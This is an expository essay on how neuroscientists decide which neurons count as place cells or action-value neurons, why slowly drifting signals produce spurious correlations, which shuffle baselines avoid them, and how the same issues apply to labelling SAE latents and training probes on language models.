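The peak method takes the highest value on the cell's map. The researcher then shifts the cell's whole activity trace in time by a random amount of at least 5 seconds, so that it no longer lines up with the animal's positions, and redraws the map. After 500 repeats, the cell counts as a place cell if its real peak is higher than 99 per cent of the shuffled peaks.

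The stability method correlates a cell's map from the first half of the session with its map from the second half. It then correlates the cell's first-half map with the second-half maps of other cells, drawn at random 100 times. The cell passes if its own correlation is above the 95th percentile of these correlations, even if its map has no clear peak.

The combination method applies a list of rules to the place field, the stretch of track where the cell is most active. Activity there must exceed the baseline by a quarter of the difference between baseline and peak, over a continuous stretch of 20 to 120 cm. Average activity inside the field must be at least four times the average outside, and the cell must respond clearly on at least 20 per cent of the runs. Fewer than 5 per cent of the cell's shuffled versions may pass the same rules.

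The information method shuffles the data in the same way as the peak method, but scores each cell by how much information its activity carries about position, rather than by its peak. A cell counts as a place cell if its score is higher than 95 per cent of its scores from the shuffled data.

Researchers who record from people mostly use analysis of variance (ANOVA). They calculate a firing rate for every bin on every trial, and compare how much the averages differ between bins with how much the trials differ within a bin. With B bins and n trials, the score is

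F = [n Σ(mᵢ − m)² / (B − 1)] / [Σ(rᵢⱼ − mᵢ)² / (B(n − 1))],

where rᵢⱼ is the rate in bin i on trial j, mᵢ is the average for bin i, and m is the overall average. An untuned cell should score about 1, and shuffles again supply the cut-off.

### A single spike scores 3.32 bits

The usual information score comes from William Skaggs and colleagues, who proposed it in 1993:

I = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ/r) log₂(rᵢ/r).

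Here pᵢ is the share of time the animal spent in bin i, rᵢ is the cell's firing rate there, and r is its overall average rate. The result is in bits per spike. A cell that fires at the same rate everywhere scores zero, because rᵢ/r is 1 in every bin and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Souza, Pavão and colleagues (2018), in *On Information Metrics for Spatial Coding*, derive the formula from mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They take a time window Δt short enough that the cell fires at most once, so the probability of a spike in bin i is rᵢΔt. Substituting this into the formula for mutual information and dropping the terms in Δt² leaves Δt × Σ pᵢrᵢ log₂(rᵢ/r). Dividing by Δt gives bits per second, and dividing that by r gives bits per spike. The result includes only average firing rates, so the score, like a tuning curve,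 does not capture differences between trials.

The score is also strongly biased upward when a cell fires few spikes. Suppose an animal spends equal time in ten bins and a cell fires one spike in the whole session. The bin with the spike has a rate ten times the average, and the others have a rate of zero. The sum is 0.1 × 10 × log₂10 = 3.32 bits, the highest score possible with ten bins. The cell gets this score wherever the spike falls and whatever caused it. A second spike in a different bin lowers the score only to 2.32 bits. An untuned cell that fires at random must fire nearly 30 spikes before its expected score falls below 0.25 bits, a cut-off some laboratories use.

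Shuffling excludes a cell that fired only one spike, because its shuffled versions also score 3.32. A fixed cut-off below 3.32 would count that cell as a place cell.

A high background rate has the opposite effect. A cell that fires 10 times a second in one of ten bins and once a second in the rest scores 0.82. If it fired 10 more spikes a second everywhere, so that the rates were 20 and 11, it would score 0.03. Souza and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the map doesn't make it harder for an observer to work out where the animal is. In real neurons it usually does, since faster firing tends to be more variable, but hardly enough to justify a 26-fold drop in the score.

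They tested this by training a decoder to guess position from one cell's firing rate. Among simulated cells from which the decoder guessed correctly about 10 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of 4 per cent, a classic place cell scored about 2 bits per spike, while an interneuron-like cell with fast background firing scored about 0.01. They also analysed 75 sessions from three rats running on a track, ranking the cells in each session by bits per spike and again by mutual information. The top 40 per cent of the two lists typically had less than 20 per cent of their cells in common. Two unrelated rankings would share more than that, so the cells ranked highly by bits per spike were apparently ones that mutual information ranked low. Bits per second, which is divided by the cell's mean firing rate to give bits per spike, agreed with mutual information on about 90 per cent.

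Using the decoder as a benchmark somewhat favors mutual information, because both use the firing rates from individual trials. But once the team expressed each cell's scores relative to scores from shuffled versions of its data, all three measures tracked decoding about equally well. Most of their disagreement had come from differences in the cells' firing rates.

### Four methods on the same mice

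Grijseels and colleagues first tried the four imaging methods on simulated data, where they knew which cells were place cells. Each data set had 20 place cells, with bell-shaped fields 50 cm wide on a 200 cm track, and 80 cells that produced only noise. The peak, stability and information methods found nearly all the place cells. The combination method levelled off at 79 per cent. It found no place cells with fields narrower than 40 cm or wider than 160 cm.

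For false alarms, the paper reports "specificity", which it describes as precision, the share of labelled cells that really are place cells. But its equation, TN/(TN + FP), is the standard one for specificity, the share of non-place cells that a method correctly rejects. The reported values, 0.99 for the peak method and 0.95 for the information method, fit the equation rather than the description, as expected from rules that let through 1 and 5 per cent of shuffles.

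This matters most for the stability method, whose specificity fell to 0.76 when the simulated mice ran the track 100 times. At that specificity, the method would label about 19 of 80 noise cells as place cells, along with at most 20 real ones. About half of its labels would therefore be wrong, rather than the maximum of 23 per cent given in the paper. Even the information method, with a specificity of 0.95, would label 4 noise cells along with the 20 real ones.

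The team then applied the methods to real recordings of 992 cells from four mice, made over eight sessions. The mice ran through a virtual corridor and had no task. The information method labelled 47.0 per cent of cells as place cells, the peak method 34.5 per cent, the stability method 16.5 per cent and the combination method 3.9 per cent. Only 1.1 per cent, about 11 cells, passed all four.

The table shows how many cells passed both methods in each pair. The "expected" column is the product of the two methods' overall percentages, a rough estimate of the overlap if the methods were unrelated.

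| Pair of methods | Cells passing both | Expected if unrelated | Share of the smaller group that passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak and information | 28.7% | 16.2% | 83% |
| Stability and information | 12.8% | 7.8% | 78% |
| Peak and stability | 11.1% | 5.7% | 67% |
| Combination and information | 3.2% | 1.8% | 82% |
| Peak and combination | 2.8% | 1.3% | 72% |
| Stability and combination | 1.1% | 0.6% | 28% |

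Grijseels and colleagues conclude that the methods pick out largely independent populations, except for the peak and information methods, because only that pair overlapped significantly more than chance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from eight sessions. All six overlaps were larger than expected, two of the other pairs came close to significance (p = 0.059 and 0.084), and most cells in the smaller groups were also in the larger ones. The combination method labelled only 3.9 per cent of cells, so no more than 3.9 per cent could have passed all four methods. The methods seem to differ mainly in how strict they are, though they also test for different properties.

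The peak and information methods agree best because they use the same shuffles. They disagree about cells near the cut-off, which one method sets at the top 1 per cent and the other at the top 5. They also disagree about cells whose activity climbs steadily along the track, because that activity gives information about position without forming much of a peak.

The stability method gives different results from the other two mostly for cells whose fields appear, vanish or move during the session. A cell with a sharp field near the start of the track in the first half of the session and near the end of the track in the second half can have two good peaks but a poor correlation between the halves. Comparing odd runs with even runs would let many of these cells pass, but whether they should pass depends partly on what a place cell is.

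The combination method differs from the peak and information methods because it rejects fields of the wrong width, fields with too much activity outside them, and cells that respond on too few runs. It overlaps least with the stability method, which has no rule about field width or activity outside the field but requires the map to last. The combination method's low total also depends heavily on its shuffle, which moves chunks of the recording around. When the team used the peak method's shuffle instead, the share of cells labelled as place cells rose from 3.9 to 14.8 per cent. They had also left out the published method's cleaning step because it rejected all their cells.

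They recommend the peak method for most purposes, largely because it did best in the simulations. But all the simulated place cells had bell-shaped fields, which a test for peaks should detect well. Their warning about behaviour is more broadly useful. The combination method missed more than half of the simulated place cells when mice made only 10 runs, so a strain of mice that runs less could appear to have fewer place cells even if its hippocampus is normal.

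### Rats and people

The problem is made worse because rodent and human studies tend to use different statistics. Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, list 22 rodent studies, most of which use the Skaggs score, often with a stability test. Eight apply a fixed cut-off of 0.25, 0.4 or 0.5 bits per spike. Most of the human studies they list use ANOVA. A reported difference between rats and people could therefore result from the choice of statistic.

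To find out, they ran both methods on both species. The rat data came from four animals on a 250 cm track, with 3,089 neurons for runs in one direction and 3,338 for the other. The human data came from 306 neurons in 19 epilepsy patients. A computer moved the patients along a virtual track while they learned where objects were.

| Comparison with ANOVA | Both | ANOVA only | Skaggs only |
|---|---|---|---|
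| Rats, Skaggs score tested by shuffling | 69.4% | 14.1% | 4.6% |
| Rats, Skaggs score above 0.25 | 57.5% | 26.0% | 9.4% |
| People, Skaggs score tested by shuffling | 12.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| People, Skaggs score above 0.25 | 1.0% | 13.1% | 9.1% |

When the cut-offs came from shuffles, the two scores gave the same classification for more than four-fifths of the rat neurons and nearly 95 per cent of the human ones, though most of the human matches were cells that neither score classed as place cells. The fixed cut-off did much worse and was close to useless in people. ANOVA picked 14.1 per cent of the human neurons and the fixed cut-off picked 10.1 per cent. Only 1.0 per cent (three neurons) were picked by both, compared with the 1.4 per cent or so expected if the two rules were unrelated.

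The bias from sparse firing probably explains much of this. The team divided the human track into 40 bins, and with 40 bins, an untuned cell needs around 120 spikes before its expected score drops below 0.25. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that using more bins raises the Skaggs score and lowers F, while smoothing the map does the reverse. A cut-off of 0.25 is therefore easier to pass when a laboratory uses more bins.

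In simulations, the Skaggs score depended mostly on the ratio of the peak rate to the average rate. It barely changed when a field disappeared on some trials or shifted between trials, while F dropped sharply in both cases. On a track of 50 bins, the Skaggs score was highest for bell-shaped fields with a standard deviation of 2 or 3 bins, and F was highest for those with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 bins. Laboratories that use the Skaggs score usually add a separate stability test, which partly compensates for the score's insensitivity to differences between trials.

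Every method labelled a larger share of rat neurons than human neurons as place cells. ANOVA labelled 83.5 per cent of the rat neurons and 14.1 per cent of the human ones, or 43 of 306. A 5 per cent test would label about 15 of those 306 by chance alone. These results don't show that people have fewer place cells than rats, because the rats were walking through a real place for water, while the patients were watching a screen in hospital.

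### Is there a boundary to find?

These disputes would be easier to settle if hippocampal neurons fell into two distinct groups, because the cut-off could go between them. Talpir and colleagues tested for this by simulating populations with different fractions of place cells and finding which best matched recordings from mice. In familiar environments, the best match was a population made up entirely of place cells. In new environments the best-matching fraction was lower, but many of the cells that ordinary tests rejected did respond to position and had unstable fields.

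The proportion of cells classified as place cells also varies with the environment in other laboratories' data. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* reports that about 94 per cent of active cells were place cells in each of two mazes and 79 per cent in an open field. *Place field dynamics in retrosplenial cortex compared to hippocampus* used stricter criteria and classified 40 per cent of hippocampal cells as place cells in a familiar environment and 28 per cent in a new one.

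A mathematical model suggests why a fixed class of place cells may not exist. *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities* (Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak, 2025) models each cell's input as a Gaussian process, a randomly drawn smooth curve over the environment whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The cell fires wherever the curve rises above a threshold, and each stretch above the threshold is a place field. A cell would receive such input if it added up signals from many other neurons, each weighted at random.

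The model's two parameters are the threshold θ, measured in standard deviations of the input, and the distance σ over which the input stays similar. The Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of fields on a track of length L as about (L/2πσ) × e^(−θ²/2). When the threshold is high, the number of fields per cell follows a Poisson distribution.

With θ = 2 and σ = 20 cm, a cell on a 2-metre track has 0.22 fields on average, and about 81 per cent of cells have none. An experimenter would report that a fifth of the cells are place cells. On a 20-metre track, the average is 2.2 fields and only about 12 per cent of cells have none, although every cell follows the same rule. The silent cells on the short track also have input that varies with position, but it doesn't reach the threshold there.

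The evidence for the model is good. Using data from bats flying through a 200-metre tunnel, Mainali and colleagues set the model's two parameters from the average field size and the average gap between fields, and the model then reproduced the full distributions of both. It fitted field sizes better than a log-normal curve, which has one more parameter. It also matched field areas in rats exploring an 18.6-square-metre arena and field volumes in bats flying around a room. However, these comparisons include only fields that had already passed a detection rule, and agreement with the model doesn't rule out some cells having lower thresholds than others. The fit supports random input as a sufficient explanation of the fields, but it doesn't show that there are no distinct classes of cells.

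One reply is that a label can be useful without a sharp boundary. Blood pressure varies continuously, but doctors still diagnose hypertension with a cut-off, because treating people above it does more good than treating people below it. "Place cell" can be a good name for cells with strong, reliable fields even if other cells have progressively weaker ones. An experimenter who wants to follow twenty cells for a week needs a rule for choosing them, and almost any sensible rule will do.

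This seems right for choosing cells, but a claim like "a third of the cells are place cells" still has meaning only together with the rule, the environment and the amount of data. The amount of data matters when the rule is a significance test, because weaker tuning passes as trials accumulate, so a longer session can yield more place cells even if the brain hasn't changed. Researchers also shouldn't treat the rejected cells as a group with no spatial signal, since Grijseels and colleagues found some information about position even in the cells that their two most lenient methods had rejected. Similar problems arise with grid cells, which researchers select using a "grid score" that measures how closely a cell's firing map resembles a triangular lattice.

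### Labelling latents and artificial neurons

Anyone who labels the units of a language model faces the same choices. Suppose a researcher wants to find the SAE latents for tax and has 50,000 passages, 1,000 of them about tax. Five hypothetical latents respond as follows.

| Latent | Passages that activate it | Of these, about tax | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 114 | 95% | 11% |
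| B | 400 | 340 | 85% | 34% |
| C | 1,100 | 770 | 70% | 77% |
| D | 3,600 | 900 | 25% | 90% |
| E | 12,000 | 960 | 8% | 96% |

A rule that requires 80 per cent precision selects A and B, while one that requires 80 per cent recall selects D and E. Both leave out C, which has the best balance of precision and recall. From the same five rows, one researcher could report that the model has narrow latents for particular kinds of tax document, and another that it has broad latents for money and numbers.

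Ignoring weak activations can change a unit's label, as with the Canada unit. If D then responded to only 800 passages, 680 of them about tax, its precision would be 85 per cent and its recall 68 per cent, and it would move from the second list to the first.

Latents that rarely activate have the single-spike problem. A latent that activates on one passage has 100 per cent precision for whatever that passage is about. If 2 per cent of passages were about tax and 10,000 latents each activated on one passage at random, about 200 of them would look like perfect tax latents. A shuffle test at the 5 per cent level wouldn't remove them, because the probability of a random hit on tax is only 2 per cent. The researcher should set a minimum number of activations, as Zhang and colleagues did when they left out rat neurons with fewer than 50 spikes. The researcher also needs a stricter test that allows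 for the number of latents.

The choice of rule should depend on its purpose. Someone building a monitor that must not miss discussions of tax evasion needs recall, while someone who wants to say what a latent means when it is active needs precision. For a claim about the model as a whole, a plot of precision against recall for every latent is better than a count above one cut-off, because it shows whether the latents fall into groups or spread out evenly. If the researcher uses cut-offs, the report should give the number passing each rule and the number passing both, along with the overlap expected by chance and the largest overlap possible. In the mouse data, 1.1 per cent of cells passed all four tests, compared with about 0.1 per cent expected if the tests were unrelated and a maximum of 3.9 per cent set by the strictest test. Without those two comparisons, the 1.1 per cent would look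 like almost complete disagreement between the tests.

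## Building a chance baseline when signals drift slowly

Shuffle tests for tuning curves and place cells depend on how the data are shuffled. Randomly reassigning spike counts to trials is valid only if the trials are independent, and in neural recordings they rarely are. Animals get tired or lose interest, and electrodes move slowly through the tissue, so a neuron's count on one trial tends to be close to its count on the trial before. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a neuron that an electrode picks up for the first 100 trials and then loses. If most stimuli during those 100 trials appeared on the left, the neuron will seem to prefer the left.

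*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) takes its name for these accidents from the statistician Udny Yule, who in 1926 described an apparent correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England.

### What 1,000 samples are worth

Suppose two unrelated signals each follow a first-order autoregressive process, in which every value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous value plus fresh noise:

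xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

With φ = 0.9, neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9, samples two steps apart have a correlation of 0.81, and samples twenty steps apart still have one of about 0.12. A researcher who records 1,000 samples of each signal and correlates them will get zero on average, since nothing connects the two. But any single result can land a long way from zero. For independent samples, the variance of the correlation is about 1/n. For two autoregressive signals it is about

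(1/n) × (1 + φ₁φ₂)/(1 − φ₁φ₂).

When both φ values are 0.9, the second factor is 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5, so the 1,000 samples carry as much information about the correlation as 105 independent ones.

The usual 5 per cent test is designed for independent samples. It counts a correlation as significant if it is more than 0.062 from zero, which would be 1.96 standard deviations for such samples. The true standard deviation here is 0.098, so the cut-off is only 0.64 standard deviations from zero, and correlations between unrelated signals fall beyond it 53 per cent of the time.

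| Autocorrelation of both signals | Independent samples that 1,000 are worth | False positives from a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 220 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 105 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 10 | about 84% |

Recording for longer doesn't reduce the false positive rate. With 10,000 samples, the cut-off and the true standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the rate stays at 53 per cent. For a random walk, where φ is 1 and the signal never settles around a fixed level, the rate rises as the recording gets longer.

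If either φ in the formula is zero, the product is zero and the ordinary test is correct, however slowly the other signal drifts. The test is therefore much more reliable when the experimenter draws the stimulus at random on every trial than when the stimulus changes every 50 trials.

### Neurons that follow the price of Bitcoin

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, showed how large the problem can be in real data. Meijer took public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice watching visual stimuli and correlated them with cryptocurrency prices at the time of each recording. He found a significant correlation with the price of Bitcoin in 70.5 per cent of the neurons and with the price of Ethereum in 68.8 per cent.

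A Bonferroni correction, which makes the cut-off stricter as the number of tests grows, still left 34.7 and 33.9 per cent of neurons passing. The correction works only if each test is valid on its own, and none of these were. When Meijer replaced the prices with random numbers, 4.9 per cent of neurons passed the uncorrected test, as the formula predicts for a signal with no autocorrelation. Filtering the slow trends out of the prices also removed a large part of the effect. Measuring the neurons in short windows, as most experiments do, made little difference. With 500 windows of 300 milliseconds scattered over each session, about 60 per cent of neurons still correlated with the Bitcoin price.

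Shuffling the prices left 41.5 per cent of neurons significant. A shuffle turns the prices into a random sequence, so in principle this test should do no better than the ordinary one. The drop from 70 per cent may only mean that the shuffle test counted correlations in one direction, since a one-directional test should flag a little under 40 per cent of neurons. Comparing each neuron's correlation with its correlations to prices from other dates did work, and brought the figure down to 5.6 per cent.

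### Do neurons represent the value of actions?

Nobody thinks mice follow Bitcoin, but similar statistics supported a widely accepted claim about how animals make decisions. According to a popular theory, an animal that chooses repeatedly between two actions keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect from each, called its action value. In the standard model, Q-learning, each choice moves the value Q of the chosen action a fraction α of the way towards the reward R that followed:

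Q ← Q + α(R − Q).

The value of the other action stays the same. Since the learning rate α is usually small, the action value Q changes slowly. Several prominent studies reported that 10 to 40 per cent of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, followed one of the two action values.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the usual method of identifying action-value neurons on a simulated experiment. Each session had four blocks and about 174 trials, and the reward probabilities changed only between blocks. A neuron counted as an action-value neuron if its spike counts were significantly related to exactly one of the two action values. The method identified 42 per cent of 20,000 simulated neurons that followed an action value, and missed the rest because of noise. They then tested 20,000 neurons whose firing rates took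 a small random step after each trial and had no connection with the task. The method also identified 42 per cent of these, although just under 10 per cent were expected by chance. In this simulation, passing the test was therefore no evidence that a neuron followed an action value.

Real neurons may not drift like a random walk, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein repeated the analysis with recordings from unrelated experiments, pairing each neuron with action values from their simulated sessions. The method classed 36 per cent of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons. It did the same for 23 per cent of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which weren't choosing anything, and for 43 per cent of neurons from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

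To address this, they compared each neuron with action values from other sessions, since a real action-value neuron should follow the values of its own session most closely. On simulated data, this test identified 29 per cent of the real action-value neurons and flagged random-walk neurons about as often as expected by chance. They also applied it to 214 basal ganglia neurons from an earlier study of rats, testing each in three phases of the task. The ordinary regression classed 32 per cent as action-value neurons, compared with 3.6 per cent for the new test.

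The pair concluded that they had failed to detect action values there, which is a fair summary but doesn't mean there were none. They used a 1 per cent level, so two tests per neuron should flag about 2 per cent of neurons by chance. The small excess is hard to interpret because each neuron counts three times. The test also misses most real action-value neurons in a simulation, so it could easily miss a modest number in a rat.

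Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised a second objection, unrelated to drift. They simulated an animal that learned which action to choose without computing action values, and neurons that tracked its probability of choosing one action. The method classed 38 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing an action depends on how the two options compare, so it correlates with both estimated values. Noise often makes one of these correlations non-significant, and the method then treats it as absent.

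### The reply

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) responded in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their earlier recordings from 27 rats, which had chosen between two arms of a maze over 383 sessions. The 3.6 per cent figure came from different data, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

They used four baselines. The first paired each neuron with behaviour from other sessions. The second paired it with sessions simulated from a learning model fitted to the same rat. The other two replaced the neural data using phase randomisation, which breaks a signal into sine waves, keeps the size of each wave, and randomises where it starts. The result fluctuates as much as the original, and at the same speeds, but the rises and falls come at different times. One of these two versions also keeps the original distribution of spike counts. On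 simulated neurons with no value signal, an ordinary regression flagged more than 10 per cent as having one, when it should have flagged 5 per cent. All four baselines gave about 5 per cent.

The team then tested 2,613 real neurons from eight brain areas. With the simulated sessions and with both versions of phase randomisation, they found more action-value neurons than chance predicts in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. With session permutation, they found somewhat fewer, but still more than chance predicts in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and part of the striatum.

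Shin and colleagues also argued that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. Each session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better arm switched sides with each new block. Sessions could differ only in which side was better first, so the action values in any two sessions rose and fell roughly together or roughly in opposition. A neuron that truly followed an action value in its own session would also correlate, positively or negatively, with the values from other sessions, so its real score would hardly stand out. Simulated sessions with the same blocks have a milder version of this problem. The team considered phase randomisation more accurate for experiments like theirs.

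Shin and colleagues are right about session permutation, but their case for phase randomisation is weaker. Harris had tried phase randomisation on simulated neurons with slow drifts and step-like changes, and it produced many false positives. Shin and colleagues checked it on simulated neurons that drifted much faster. The underlying firing rate kept 0.8 of its value from one trial to the next, so the correlation fell to about 0.01 after 20 trials, or half a block. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had warned that the correlations that matter most last for tens of trials. The session permutation result is therefore better evidence against the drift explanation, because some areas stayed above chance even though the test was biased against them.

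The second objection has held up better. Many of the rat neurons that responded to an action value also followed the sum of the two values or their difference, and the difference is a stand-in for the probability of choice. The share that followed an action value but neither of these was at most 23 per cent in any area, and zero in at least one. Shin and colleagues think the neurons carry different mixtures of value signals and don't fall into sharp categories. If so, drift doesn't account for the signals, but the term "action-value neuron" has much the same problem as "place cell", because it names one part of a continuous range.

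### What different baselines preserve

Harris defines a correlation between two signals over time as a relationship that would appear again if someone repeated the whole experiment. By that definition, one session is one observation, however many trials it contains. A good baseline consists of other sessions that could have happened if the two signals were unrelated but kept all their drift.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys | Main weakness |
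|---|---|---|---|
| Trial shuffle | The set of values in each signal | Their order, including all drift | Too many false positives when both signals are slow |
| Circular shift | Nearly all the drift in each signal | The alignment between the signals | Creates a jump where the end of the recording meets the start |
| Session permutation | Both signals exactly as recorded | The pairing of activity with behaviour from the same session | Too strict if sessions are alike; needs several sessions |
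| Simulated session | The neural data and the rule that generated the other signal | The particular sequence that occurred | Needs a known random rule or a good model of behaviour |
| Phase randomisation | The amount of fluctuation at each speed | The timing of changes, and the shape of steps | Unreliable for signals with steps or session-long trends |

Circular shifting moves one signal along in time and puts whatever falls off the end back at the start. If the neuron was firing faster by the end of the session, this creates a jump in the middle of the shifted data. The jump makes the shifted data worse at predicting behaviour, so the real data look good by comparison. Phase randomisation has a related problem because it produces signals whose end joins smoothly to their start, unlike real recordings.

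Harris recommends a linear shift instead when only one session is available. The researcher correlates the middle stretch of the behaviour with the neural activity from the same period, then with stretches of activity that start earlier or later. With 19 shifts in each direction, the researcher accepts the unshifted correlation only if it is the strongest of all 39. This keeps false positives at or below 5 per cent, provided one of the signals has no consistent trend over a session. In Harris's simulations the rate was just under 3 per cent.

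Testing predictions on held-out trials does not prevent false positives when signals drift slowly. Harris simulated ten neurons over 200 trials and used them to predict an unrelated behaviour. When trials were held out at random, the predictions beat a guess made without the neurons in all 1,000 simulated sessions, because every held-out trial had close neighbours in the training data. Holding out blocks of consecutive trials still gave false positives in 54 per cent of sessions for a behaviour that switched between two states, and in 92 per cent for one that varied continuously.

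Session permutation avoids these problems but needs enough sessions. With five sessions, the neural and behavioural data can be paired in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120. The test can also pick up links between neural data and behaviour that come from differences between sessions rather than from single trials. For example, if an animal's performance and the quality of the recording both decline from day to day, each session's neural data will match its own behaviour best.

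### A shuffle that tests the wrong hypothesis

A shuffle can be a valid test of something that isn't in dispute. Many psychologists believe that attention switches between objects rhythmically, three to eight times a second. In a typical experiment, a flash draws attention to one of two places, and a faint target appears after a variable delay. The researchers plot how often people detect the target at each delay, break the curve into frequencies, and look for a peak. To decide whether a peak is real, they shuffle the delays among the trials and see how often a peak that large appears.

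This shuffle removes every kind of structure in time, as Brookshire (2022) points out in *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*. If detection simply dips after the flash and then recovers, the real curve has more structure than the shuffled ones, and the analysis can report a rhythm. Brookshire simulated experiments in which accuracy followed a random walk with no rhythm, and two published versions of the analysis found a rhythm in 46 and 84 per cent of them.

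An alternative baseline keeps the drift and leaves out only the rhythm. Brookshire fitted a first-order autoregressive model to each curve and generated surrogate curves from it, which cut the false positives to 4.4 per cent. Four published studies had reported 11 significant rhythms in 23 curves. With the new baseline, none of the curves had a significant rhythm, and a second method, from climate science, gave the same result.

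That doesn't show the rhythms are absent, because both methods missed most simulated rhythms below 4 cycles a second and most of those in which accuracy varied by less than 20 percentage points. The autoregressive test is more sensitive when run on each participant separately, and it then finds rhythms in three of the four data sets. *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* reports both rhythmic and non-rhythmic structure across five experiments. So the rhythms may well be real, but the original shuffles couldn't have shown that they were.

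### Baselines for a whole brain

The International Brain Laboratory had to choose baselines for many variables at once. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories and isolated 75,708 single neurons. On each trial, a stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. After the first 90 trials, the stimulus appeared on one side with 80% probability for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and the favoured side then switched for the next block.

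The team chose each baseline according to how the variable was generated. A computer had picked the side of the stimulus by a known random rule, so they ran the rule again, typically 200 times, and checked whether neural activity predicted the real sequence better than the new ones. The mouse's choices followed no known rule, so they fitted a model of decision-making to each session and used it to generate choices for simulated stimuli. They had no good model of wheel speed, so they used "imposter" sessions from other mice. The companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, extends the approach to individual neurons by comparing each one's weight in a decoder with its weights from 200 simulated sessions.

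This is much more careful than a trial shuffle, although the baseline for choices depends on the model of behaviour. Mice became slower and less accurate towards the end of a session. If the model omits this decline, its simulated choices lack a trend that the real choices may share with the neurons. When analysing how population activity unfolds over time, the team still permuted trials, but swapped labels only among trials that matched on the other variables. That seems reasonable for the stimulus, which the computer drew afresh on every trial, but less safe for choices. For one analysis they found no suitable baseline, and they reported effect sizes without claiming significance.

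With a careful baseline, surprisingly few neurons may pass a test. In the first tenth of a second after the stimulus appeared, only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded differently to stimuli on the left and right in the single-neuron test, which also controlled for the mouse's choice and the block. Part of the reason is probably that many of the neurons didn't respond to the part of the screen where the stimulus appeared.

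Redrawing the stimuli is harder when they depend on the animal's actions. In the task that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated, a block ended only once the subject had chosen the better action often enough, so a new random sequence might not fit the subject's actual choices. For such designs, *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests that take the subject's earlier actions into account when redrawing the stimuli.

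### Documents as sessions

Language model activations are also correlated within a document, because its tokens tend to share topic, style and vocabulary. Suppose a researcher has 200 transcripts of 500 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total, with half the transcripts labelled deceptive, and tests whether an SAE latent is more active in the deceptive half. If the latent's activations on two tokens from the same transcript have a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the difference between the halves is about 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 51 times what the formula for independent tokens gives. The sample is then equivalent to about 2,000 independent tokens, and a test at the 5 per cent level that ignores the correlation would flag a latent unrelated to deception 78 per cent of the time. The simplest fix is to average the latent over each transcript and compare the 100 deceptive transcripts' averages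 with the other 100.

Probes need more care because they can learn to recognise individual documents. A linear probe with 4,000 inputs can often fit any labelling of 200 transcripts, even a random one. If the researcher splits the tokens at random, the same transcripts appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe seems to generalise, much as Harris's simulated neurons did on held-out trials. Each document should therefore go entirely into one set or the other. To get a baseline, the researcher can permute the labels among whole documents and retrain the probe each time. Documents that share an author or a template should stay together in the split, and usually in the permutation.

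When labels vary within a document, the equivalent of session permutation is to give each document the whole sequence of labels from another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this with artificial sequences, including strings of nested brackets in which the model has to track how many are open. On the brackets, control probes trained on the swapped labels scored between 24.15 and 24.32 per cent, very close to the 24.23 per cent achievable from position in the sequence alone, while the real probes reached 100 per cent. Swapping whole sequences preserves any trend from the start to the end of a text, so a probe can't beat this baseline by using position alone. Swapping is harder with real documents because they differ in length.

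Language model researchers are in a better position than most neuroscientists because they can have thousands of "sessions". They lose this advantage when they follow a model through training. A latent's strength and a benchmark score may both rise steadily over 50 saved versions of a model, but all 50 come from one training run and so count as one session. Almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the score. A convincing test would need several runs with different random seeds.

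### Control tasks for probes

Probing researchers have a slightly different worry, that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself even if the model represents nothing relevant. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang built a baseline for this by giving each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the label "verb", every "dog" was labelled a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which label goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When they probed for parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

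The control task assumes that the model's activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which worked by prompting the model, scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. One likely reason for the high control score is that activations usually preserve which word the model has just read, and the word determines its random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, which accounts for the effort needed to extract a property as well as the final accuracy.

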